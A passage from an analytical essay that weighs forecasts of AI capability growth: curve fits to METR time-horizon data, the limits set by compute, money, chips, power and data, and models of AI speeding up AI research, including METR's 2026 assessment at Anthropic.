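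*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a February 2026 paper by a team from the Wharton business school, fitted a simple S-curve to METR's data and estimated that the bend came in June 2025. An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the bend, so the fit left room for only one more doubling after that date.

The result is partly due to how the Wharton team measured errors. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 50% error counts equally whether a model's horizon is one minute or five hours. The Wharton team fitted its simple curve to the horizons themselves, so a 50% error counted far more for a model with a five-hour horizon than for one with a one-minute horizon. As a result, a few recent models largely determined the curve's shape.

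Soon afterwards METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, roughly twice its figure for GPT-5.2, the best model of late 2025. The uncertainty range started at five hours, so this estimate alone could not rule out a flattening. But METR's chart had reached 16 hours by the time Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and the November figure was higher still, so the simple curve had failed within a year.

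The team's second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability an AI system gains from its initial training and one for reasoning, in which the system works through a problem in steps before answering. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so total growth slows when either component flattens and stops once both have. According to this model, basic ability passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and better reasoning has driven most progress since. The model also predicted that reasoning would soon pass its own inflection point, after which only another breakthrough of similar size could prevent a plateau.

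This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then falls behind it. METR's results in November showed no sign of a plateau, which counts against the model, but at METR's growth rate the months since July allowed only a little more than one doubling. The Wharton team aimed only to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. They admitted that they had tested their models only on the data they had fitted, and that nobody had verified the assumption that the components multiply.

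Independent work supports their general point about fragility. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four types of growth curve to METR's results up to early 2026. All four matched the past about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching a 50% success rate on much longer tasks.

| Assumed growth | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
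| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, so accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve in ability | almost never | almost never |

One of METR's researchers replied that the older data, which go back to 2019, would probably favour the steady exponential or a slightly faster power law. The analyst added those data and still found that the four curves fitted about equally well. Choosing between them therefore requires other evidence, such as knowledge of what is causing the growth.

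### Trends that flattened and trends that did not

Scott Alexander describes the airspeed record as three or four S-curves in a row in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. Engineers improved propeller aircraft until they neared their limits, then switched to jets and improved those. The last kind of engine reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a better one. An American spy plane set that record in 1976 and still holds it. A forecaster who extended the 1950s trend would have expected today's passengers to cross the Atlantic in minutes. The airspeed record also fits the second Wharton model, because growth continued as long as new technologies replaced the old ones.

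Solar power is Alexander's example of the opposite mistake. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* predicted that annual additions of solar capacity would soon stop growing, but they kept growing. Similarly, the United Nations kept predicting that the decline in countries with falling birth rates was about to level off, but the rates kept falling. They can't fall for ever, and South Korea's may have levelled off recently, but only long after the first forecasts that it would.

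Alexander's cases show that a person can be certain a trend will end and still have no idea when. Someone who answers a projection by pointing out that all exponentials become S-curves hasn't said whether the bend will come before or after the next 11.5 doublings. The cases don't show how often people are wrong when they announce a bend, because Alexander picked them to make fun of people who announce one too early.

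### Epoch's comparison of curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves by testing how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, compared the predictions with the results of the following months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The candidates ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. For time horizons, Epoch used a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means steady exponential growth.

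On three of Epoch's four measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted results best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, the one measure without acceleration, a single straight line did best.

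This is good evidence that progress sped up around 2024, but it is little evidence about whether progress will flatten, because none of the eight candidates was an S-curve and Epoch set up most of the curved ones so that they could only bend upwards. Epoch and the Wharton team both attribute the recent surge to reasoning models. In Epoch's best fit, the surge is the start of a faster trend, whereas in the Wharton model it is a boost that will wear off.

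### A default for when nobody knows

Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it. For people who don't understand the cause, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's Law, which means expecting a trend to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current period of AI growth to 2019, which makes it seven years old, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within the next two years.

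The number comes from assuming that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Suppose that *a* years have passed. The trend will end within the next *x* years only if those *a* years make up more than *a*/(*a* + *x*) of its whole life, and the chance of that is

1 − *a*/(*a* + *x*) = *x*/(*a* + *x*)

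With *a* = 7 and *x* = 2, the chance is 2/9, or 22%. It reaches one half when *x* equals *a*, so the median forecast is seven more years. Alexander also calls this the average, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few trends can last extremely long.

Applied to the earlier projections, the rule gives a 67% chance that growth lasts another 3.5 years, long enough to reach a working life at METR's current rate. It gives a 51% chance that growth lasts the 6.7 years needed at the slower rate of doubling every seven months, and a 23% chance that it lasts another 23 years.

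These percentages depend heavily on when the trend began, and Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice. The present fast rate dates only from about 2024. A two-year-old trend has a 50% chance of ending within the next two years and only a 36% chance of lasting another 3.5. The rule also covers any change in the trend's shape, so the "end" could be a further acceleration.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People pay most attention to a trend when it is dramatic, and a boom is often most dramatic shortly before it stops. For example, an investor might have first heard about internet shares at the end of 1999 because their prices were soaring, a few months before they crashed.

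Alexander concludes that people who say AI will never reach some alarming level must either offer their own model of AI progress or explain why they reject the default. That seems a fair demand to make of anyone who says "never". But the default also implies a better than one in five chance that the trend breaks within two years, so anyone who treats continued growth as certain has just as much to explain.

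### Whether the trend leads to general ability

A trend can also continue without leading anywhere important. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of solving an easy version of a problem and assuming that more of the same work would eventually produce full intelligence. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the researchers to someone who sees a monkey climb a tree and reports progress towards a moon landing. The monkey's altitude would keep rising as it climbed taller trees, but climbing trees can't get it to the moon.

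The first of four fallacies that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in her paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) is the assumption that skill at narrow tasks and general intelligence lie on one continuous scale. In her view, the obstacle between them has repeatedly been common sense, the vast background knowledge that people use without noticing.

Past benchmarks give this some support. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that a forecaster in 2013 could have used speech-recognition scores to predict speech recognition in 2015, but not the rapid improvement in reading comprehension after 2016. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading test but were still useless for most jobs. However, the example also poses a problem for sceptics, because reading comprehension did improve even though nobody could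 have predicted it.

Alexander answered a version of the objection in 2021, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. One reader had complained that it "feels like sleight-of-hand" to treat all AI progress as a line that ends in general intelligence. Alexander replied that the critics were confusing a finished program with the method that produced it. A formula for deciding parole cases will never play chess, but DeepMind used the learning method behind its Go champion to master chess and shogi, a Japanese board game. The method was therefore not completely narrow, but it was not completely general either, since it learned by playing games against itself and could not have designed a rocket.

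He expected learning methods to expand gradually from board games to video games, then to writing and art, and eventually to agents that pursue long-term goals. He thought motivation and attention were the most likely to need a breakthrough. Five years later, companies sell agents that complete tasks that take many hours, and the same models write essays and prove theorems. The monkey is a poor comparison for AI as a whole because AI systems have acquired several abilities that once seemed to need a different approach.

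Mitchell's warning still applies to the gaps in AI's abilities. O'Neill and colleagues cite a framework that scores AI on ten areas of human cognition. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. These models do well at reading, writing and mathematics but badly at storing long-term memories. Doubling the total in two years is real progress towards generality, but the total could keep rising for some time while one essential ability barely improves.

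Marcus's current version of the objection is that METR's chart covers software tasks and does not show that a model can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours. He doubts, for example, that it could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He also suspects that much of the recent improvement comes from tools added around the models, such as programs that run and check code. Whether an ability comes from the model or its tools makes little difference to a user or a victim, but it matters for the projection, because tools that check answers help most with work whose answers a computer can check.

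The training methods raise the same doubt. Companies improve models at coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, and Newsroom America notes that this is much harder when success is poorly defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models did worse on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move to test models on such tasks.

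If Dreyfus and Mitchell are right, horizons on checkable tasks should keep lengthening while results on tasks that need judgement stay flat. So far the judgement results are poor but have not stayed flat, since METR's ratings of AI-designed tests improved over the past year.

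## Checking what drives the growth and how long it can last

Several curves fit AI's past growth about equally well but diverge after the present, so a forecaster has to look at what produces the growth. AI companies buy some of the inputs, such as chips and electricity, and people can estimate the future supply of those.

### Effective compute

Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, and engineers call the total amount *compute*. A company gets more compute by spending more on chips or by buying chips that do more per dollar. It can also make better use of the compute it has, through better algorithms and better training data. *Effective compute* combines all of these:

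effective compute = spending × performance per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors multiply to give physical compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a company now needs to reach the same capability. If new methods let it match last year's model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled, which has the same effect as tripling the number of chips.

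Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply too. Electricity and chip supply limit the amount of physical compute that money can buy. Data and skilled researchers mostly affect algorithmic efficiency.

Most of the growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex vs cash flow* gives the capital spending rate for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The power figure is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the figure for algorithms is a best guess from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

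| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5× |
| Capital spending by five large technology companies | 1.7× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Computing power of new AI chips sold | 2.5× |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre | 2.3× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, including better data | 10× (plausibly 2× to 50×) |

Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch has measured since 2020. If algorithms also improved tenfold a year, effective compute would grow about fiftyfold.

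The tenfold figure is by far the least certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated algorithmic progress at about 3× a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach reports only 1.6× from experiments that held the data and model size fixed. At those rates, effective compute grows 15-fold or eightfold a year, respectively.

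These estimates differ partly because they count different things. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year for almost six years, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2 from 2019. Their designs do not seem different enough to explain that, and Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better data. Companies once trained on raw web pages, but now filter the text heavily and generate new examples aimed at particular skills. In one early case, a small model trained to copy a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. This method reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but somebody must train the larger model first.

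Skilled researchers are harder to count. There seems to be no reliable figure for how fast their number is growing, and AI now does part of their work.

### Money

Spending cannot keep growing at its present rate for long. The five companies' capital spending has risen by about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations has risen by 23%. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of the year, and it did. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* put the companies' latest quarterly spending at $230.4 billion, which was $31.8 billion more than the cash from their operations. Only Microsoft earned enough cash to pay for its spending.

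The other four can draw on reserves or borrow, and all five remain profitable. The more immediate question is whether investors will let them keep spending. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a spending cut within six months. Customers seemed less inclined to cut back. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to reduce their AI budget.

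So far the companies have hardly changed their spending plans. In October, the 2026 capital spending forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft totalled $720–740 billion, only slightly less than in July (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Microsoft had lowered its forecast because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late, which is a supply problem rather than a financial one. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, also concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

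AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing by 70% a year, it would equal all of today's world output in about nine years. Spending growth therefore has to slow well before the mid-2030s, and a loss of confidence could slow it next year.

The leading AI companies have also grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, and this source of growth will run out sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

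After that they can grow only as fast as the supply. Epoch estimates that continuing to quadruple would then require the world to more than double its AI spending every year. Spending would have to rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch thinks is possible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth. It expects growth in compute to slow around the end of the decade but not to hit a "wall", because companies that stop raising their spending still add new chips every year.

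### Chips and electricity

Chip supply is already tight. In 2025, high-speed memory and the packaging that joins it to processors were in short supply, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing power of new AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

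Running models for users takes up chips that could otherwise train new ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text people ask models to process grows about tenfold.

More factories would help, but they are slow to build. A company can buy chips in about half a year and build a data centre in one or two years, but a new chip factory takes four or five years. Investors also want to see returns from one stage before they pay for the next. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, the gap between planning a new model and releasing it. A trillion-dollar computing cluster would then arrive around 2035, instead of about 2030 as the trend implies. The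 estimate is rough, and companies can sometimes move faster, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Epoch AI originally expected electricity to be the first limit on AI scaling. Its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that companies could probably train a model with about 2 × 10^29 calculations by 2030. That would be as big a step up from the models available when it was published as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Going further would need many new power stations and far more chip production.

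So far, the difficulty has been getting power to particular places quickly. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, slow grid connections have pushed developers to plan their own gas-fired generators, though many of those projects are still at an early stage. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google DeepMind has done.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects electricity use by AI to triple by 2030, Modern Power Systems reports, which is growth of about 25% a year. OpenAI's chips have recently gained about a third more computing power per watt each year. If both rates hold, the world's AI compute will grow only about 1.7-fold a year, a sharp slowdown from 2025, when it tripled. But the IEA's forecast may be too low, since the agency repeatedly and wrongly predicted an end to the growth of solar power.

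Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, found that growth in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue to 2030. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for that to change. This doesn't contradict the more cautious estimates, because growth can be technically feasible without anyone being willing to pay for it.

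### Data and reinforcement learning

More compute helps only if there is enough data to train on. Epoch estimates, according to Longterm Wiki, that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good text, and that companies will have used it all sometime between 2026 and 2032. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* likewise predicts that the compute available in 2026 will strain the supply, and that the supply will fall far short of what the compute of 2028–2030 would need.

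Companies have partly overcome this limit through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. A model can practise mathematics this way without anyone writing new text. Reasoning models depend on this method, and on some benchmarks they were as large an advance as the Transformer design of 2017, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

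Some of that gain can happen only once. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, then raises the share to 50%. Reinforcement learning now gets 50 times as much compute, even if the company has bought no new chips. The company can't repeat that 50-fold increase, because the share can't exceed 100%. Once the share stops rising, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total training compute.

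*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown because of this limit. Even if growth slows, two years of the faster pace would leave time horizons about ten times longer than the older trend would have. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, so either companies still had room to move compute into reinforcement learning or something else had started driving the growth.

### An illustration of slow growth

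Suppose that effective compute now grows 12× a year, with 4× from hardware and 3× from algorithms, and that spending then stops rising. Hardware still contributes 1.4× a year because chips keep getting better, and algorithms contribute 1.5×, so effective compute grows 2.1× a year. These figures are illustrative, but 1.4× is close to the recent growth in chip performance per dollar, and 1.5× is close to Gundlach's low estimate for algorithms.

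| Years | Growth at 12× a year | Growth at 2.1× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12× | 2.1× |
| 6 | 3 million× | 86× |
| 10 | 62 billion× | 1,670× |
| 20 | 4 × 10^21× | 2.8 million× |

At the slow rate, effective compute still grows by a factor of about 2.8 million in twenty years, compared with six years at the fast rate. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts a similar slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the advance from the six years of scaling that began with ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

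In the example, algorithmic progress slows along with hardware because many algorithmic improvements produce their gains only with more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer with the older design it replaced. In small experiments, the Transformer was about six times as efficient. With thirty times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. Extending this trend to the size of a recent leading model gives a more than 20,000-fold gain, though that extrapolates five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

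If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from one old idea, which became more valuable as companies bought more chips. The change of design alone accounted for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the improvement would have looked far smaller if compute had not grown. Gains from better data may depend less on scale, so a researcher who credits most of the progress to data could reasonably choose a figure above 1.5.

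### Why effective compute is not capability

Since late 2024, effective compute has grown exponentially, while the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly. Each doubling of effective compute has therefore added roughly the same number of points, so each point has required more compute than the one before.

If time horizons depend only on effective compute, their doubling time in the slow-growth example would be 12 months rather than 3.6, because growth of 2.1× a year takes about 3.35 times as long as growth of 12× to produce the same multiplication. The 11.5 doublings from 27 hours to a working life would then take about eleven and a half years, instead of three and a half at the current rate.

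Each doubling could also take longer than the last. Suppose chips and algorithms stopped improving and companies only added the same number of chips each year. Doubling the stock of chips might take one year, the next doubling two years and the one after that four. Progress would continue, but it would soon be too slow for most people to notice.

Multiplying compute by the same factor may not always add the same number of points. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency also come from benchmarks, so they may overstate progress on work that is hard to mark. Epoch thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the estimates of fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

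### The case that limits will end rapid growth soon

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the EA Forum (a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively), makes the objection in detail. The post, written by someone with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, compares AI to bacteria that multiply until they reach the edge of the dish. It argues that chips are nearing physical limits and that algorithms tend to yield their largest gains early, as sorting methods did in the 1950s, and only small improvements later. It also argues that each further step in a model's progress requires multiplying the amount of data, and that if AI companies have already used a tenth of all books and web pages, the rest allows only one more tenfold increase.

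AI could perhaps generate new knowledge itself, but the author doubts it could do so quickly. A chess program can play millions of games against itself because the rules fully describe the game. Nobody can simulate the real world that well, so an AI system with a new idea about drugs or physics still has to wait for an experiment to test it. Since any one limit is enough to stop exponential growth, the author expects AI to level off near the ability of an extremely intelligent person who remembers everything humanity has written.

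The part about algorithms is the weakest, as the author conceded in the comments. One reader noted that people learn from far less text than language models do, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. The author replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, but accepted that better algorithms probably exist. The part about experiments is stronger, because faster chips do not shorten a clinical trial.

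Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reported that by 2024 larger training runs were giving smaller improvements, and that OpenAI released the model meant to be GPT-5 as GPT-4.5. It added that reasoning models had brought smaller gains, and only in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. It also cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as a human technician.

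That was in July 2025. METR's time horizons have kept lengthening quickly since then, and OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Brookings was right that one method was giving smaller returns, but it expected too little from the next. The GPT-5 that OpenAI eventually released used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described comparable gains from the new approach, for a time, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

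So far, new methods have replaced exhausted ones. This is the best argument against the claim that growth is about to end, but it rests on very few cases. If a handful of changes produced most of the past gains, the next one could come in a year or in fifteen. Researchers also found the earlier methods while their supply of chips was growing fast. If that supply grew more slowly, they could run fewer large experiments and might take longer to find a replacement just when they needed one.

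### Which limits only cause delay

Limits on money, electricity and chips mostly cause delay. They could easily make a forecast that AI will transform the economy by 2030 wrong, but they matter much less for a forecast about the next few decades. In the slow-growth example, even if chips never improved again and the stock of compute stayed fixed, algorithms improving by 1.5× a year would multiply effective compute by about 3,300 in twenty years. If algorithms stopped improving but hardware improved by 1.4× a year, effective compute would still grow by a factor of about 840. The end of the boost from reinforcement learning would also only cause delay, because growth would return to something like its earlier pace.

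A claim about decades of growth would fail only if hardware and algorithms both stalled, or if extra effective compute stopped producing extra capability. For example, if a fixed supply of chips slowed algorithmic progress to 1.2× a year, effective compute would grow only 38-fold in twenty years.

A lack of data could defeat the claim for some abilities but not others. A computer can keep setting itself new programming problems and marking the answers, but it can't quickly find out whether a research programme was worth starting or whether a patient stayed healthy for ten years. If models can learn such judgement only from slow experience, it could stall for a long time while their programming continued to improve.

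However, the limit that the EA Forum post places on AI ability is still high enough to support the argument about limited systems. A program at that limit would have the ability of a brilliant person and all of human knowledge. It could do far more than a shop's recommender or a customer-service assistant, and the author thinks people would need to change their laws in response.

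## Adding the effect of AI on AI research

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, so progress depended on how many researchers a company could hire and how many chips it could buy. AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies and help run experiments. If better AI speeds up research, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and growth can get faster.

### Compounding and feedback

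Many feedback loops keep growth going without raising the growth rate. A company earns money from its models, spends it on chips and trains better models, which earn more money. Similarly, a savings account grows because the interest earns interest, but the interest rate stays at 3%. Past trends in AI already include this sort of compounding, so a forecaster who added it to a projection would count it twice.

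When AI speeds up AI research, the feedback resembles an account whose interest rate rises with the balance. Ordinary compounding has a constant doubling time, but strong research feedback keeps shortening it. Detecting this feedback therefore requires finding shrinking doubling times and checking that AI is the cause.

Doubling times can also shorten when a faster-growing company comes to make up more of the total, even if no company's own growth speeds up. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

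### Good's argument and what it leaves out

In a 1965 paper, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion.

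If better machines are possible, it follows that an ultraintelligent machine could design one. But Good did not show how much better each machine would be, or how long it would take to design. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, the total improvement would never exceed twice the first, however many machines followed. There would also be no explosion if each machine took twice as long to design as the last, even though machines would still be designing better machines.

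The argument also doesn't need to start, as Good's did, with a machine that beats people at everything. An AI system can speed up research as soon as it is useful to the researchers, so the feedback loop can begin while people are still doing most of the work.

### A simple model of the loop

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it advances, and several recent papers apply it to AI. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how this approach works and where it fails.

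Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed number of chips can do. If a company doubles *A*, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If we assume for simplicity that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same, two numbers determine what happens to *A*.

- λ is the return to research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. At λ = 1 progress doubles, but at λ = 0.6 it rises only 1.5-fold, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
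- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of *A* divides the progress that a given effort produces by 2^β.

Together they give

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(λ−β)

where *k* is a constant that depends on the number of chips. Doubling *A* provides more researchers, which speeds up progress, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which slows progress down. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 12 months and β is 1.

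| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.32 times | the same | 0.81 times |
| Second doubling | 15.8 months | 12 months | 9.7 months |
| Fifth doubling | 36 months | 12 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 12 years | 12 months | 1.8 months |
| All ten doublings | 47 years | 10 years | 4 years 8 months |

At λ = 0.6 the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. At λ = 1 the pace is steady, so even if AI did all its own research, growth would only be exponential. At λ = 1.3 each doubling is shorter than the last, and the series 12 + 9.7 + 7.9 + … never adds up to more than about 64 months. By then *A* would have doubled infinitely many times, which is impossible, so the model must break down before the 64 months end.

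In the economic theory behind the model, λ is at most 1, since extra researchers are more likely to get in one another's way than to make each other more productive. But only the difference between λ and β matters for the pace. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, each doubling also takes 0.81 times as long as the last.

Ord's main point is that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the *generation time* shrinks towards zero. The generation time is how long a company takes to train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. Suppose that each generation takes at least a month and brings one doubling. In the example with λ = 1.3, growth would then settle at one doubling a month from about the thirteenth doubling. That is still about 4,000-fold a year, so a minimum generation time would not be very reassuring unless some other limit had come first. Ord also shows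 that growth can speed up for ever without reaching infinity on any date. Shorter and shorter doublings would therefore be evidence of feedback, but they would not prove that a singularity was coming.

The assumption about chips matters just as much, because companies keep buying more of them. Suppose AI does the research and the computing power devoted to it triples every year. With λ = 0.6 and β = 1, software would eventually grow 5.2-fold a year. If people did the research instead, and their number tripled every year, software would eventually grow only 1.9-fold a year with the same λ and β. So even feedback too weak to sustain growth on its own can make progress much faster, as long as the supply of chips keeps growing. If that supply stopped growing, software progress would gradually slow.

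The model counts how many AI researchers the chips can run, but it leaves out any gains in their intelligence. Ord therefore regards it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. However, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Ramez Naam suggests that extra copies may achieve less than they do in the model. In the experiments Naam reviewed, running more agents in parallel helped them finish many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems faded quickly. If the next advance in AI depends on a few hard problems, λ could be small even with a million agents at work.

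### METR's study of Anthropic

We can't learn the right values of λ and β from the model, but we can at least use a company's own records to check whether progress has sped up. METR examined such records at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute and headcount, and internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

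The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

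Outsiders could not see all of this speed-up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone with access only to the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with its Mythos model, and had otherwise kept to its old pace. Anthropic had recently estimated a 1.7-fold speed-up. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

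METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, though it calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have raised the pace by about two-thirds.

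### Why staff report much larger gains

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

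Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast and leaves the rest of the work unchanged, the week's work takes 54% of the time it used to, so the researcher is only 1.85 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

METR (2026) examined the same problem in a July note about Anthropic's code output, which had increased eightfold. The volume of code alone isn't enough to tell which of two explanations is right. Coding might have become much faster (at least 23-fold in one version of the calculation), while most of the extra code was worth little because researchers were held up by other parts of their work. Or coding might have sped up much less, and the extra code might have been more valuable.

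Self-reports have been wrong before. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since, so the trial is poor evidence about 2026, but it is still a good reason not to rely on polls. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Those who expected to gain most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the new trial probably understated the benefit.

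### How far to trust the twofold figure

The 1.9-fold estimate depends on choices about the data. Across METR's alternative analyses it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's early scores may have been unusually low for its models' ability, in which case some of the later rise was only catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so comparing it with them would understate its progress.

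Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a further criticism by Ord. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord also finds a speed-up of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part it was free to publish. Both can be right, but Ord's reading weakens the public evidence, and accepting Shlegeris's reply means trusting evidence that readers can't see.

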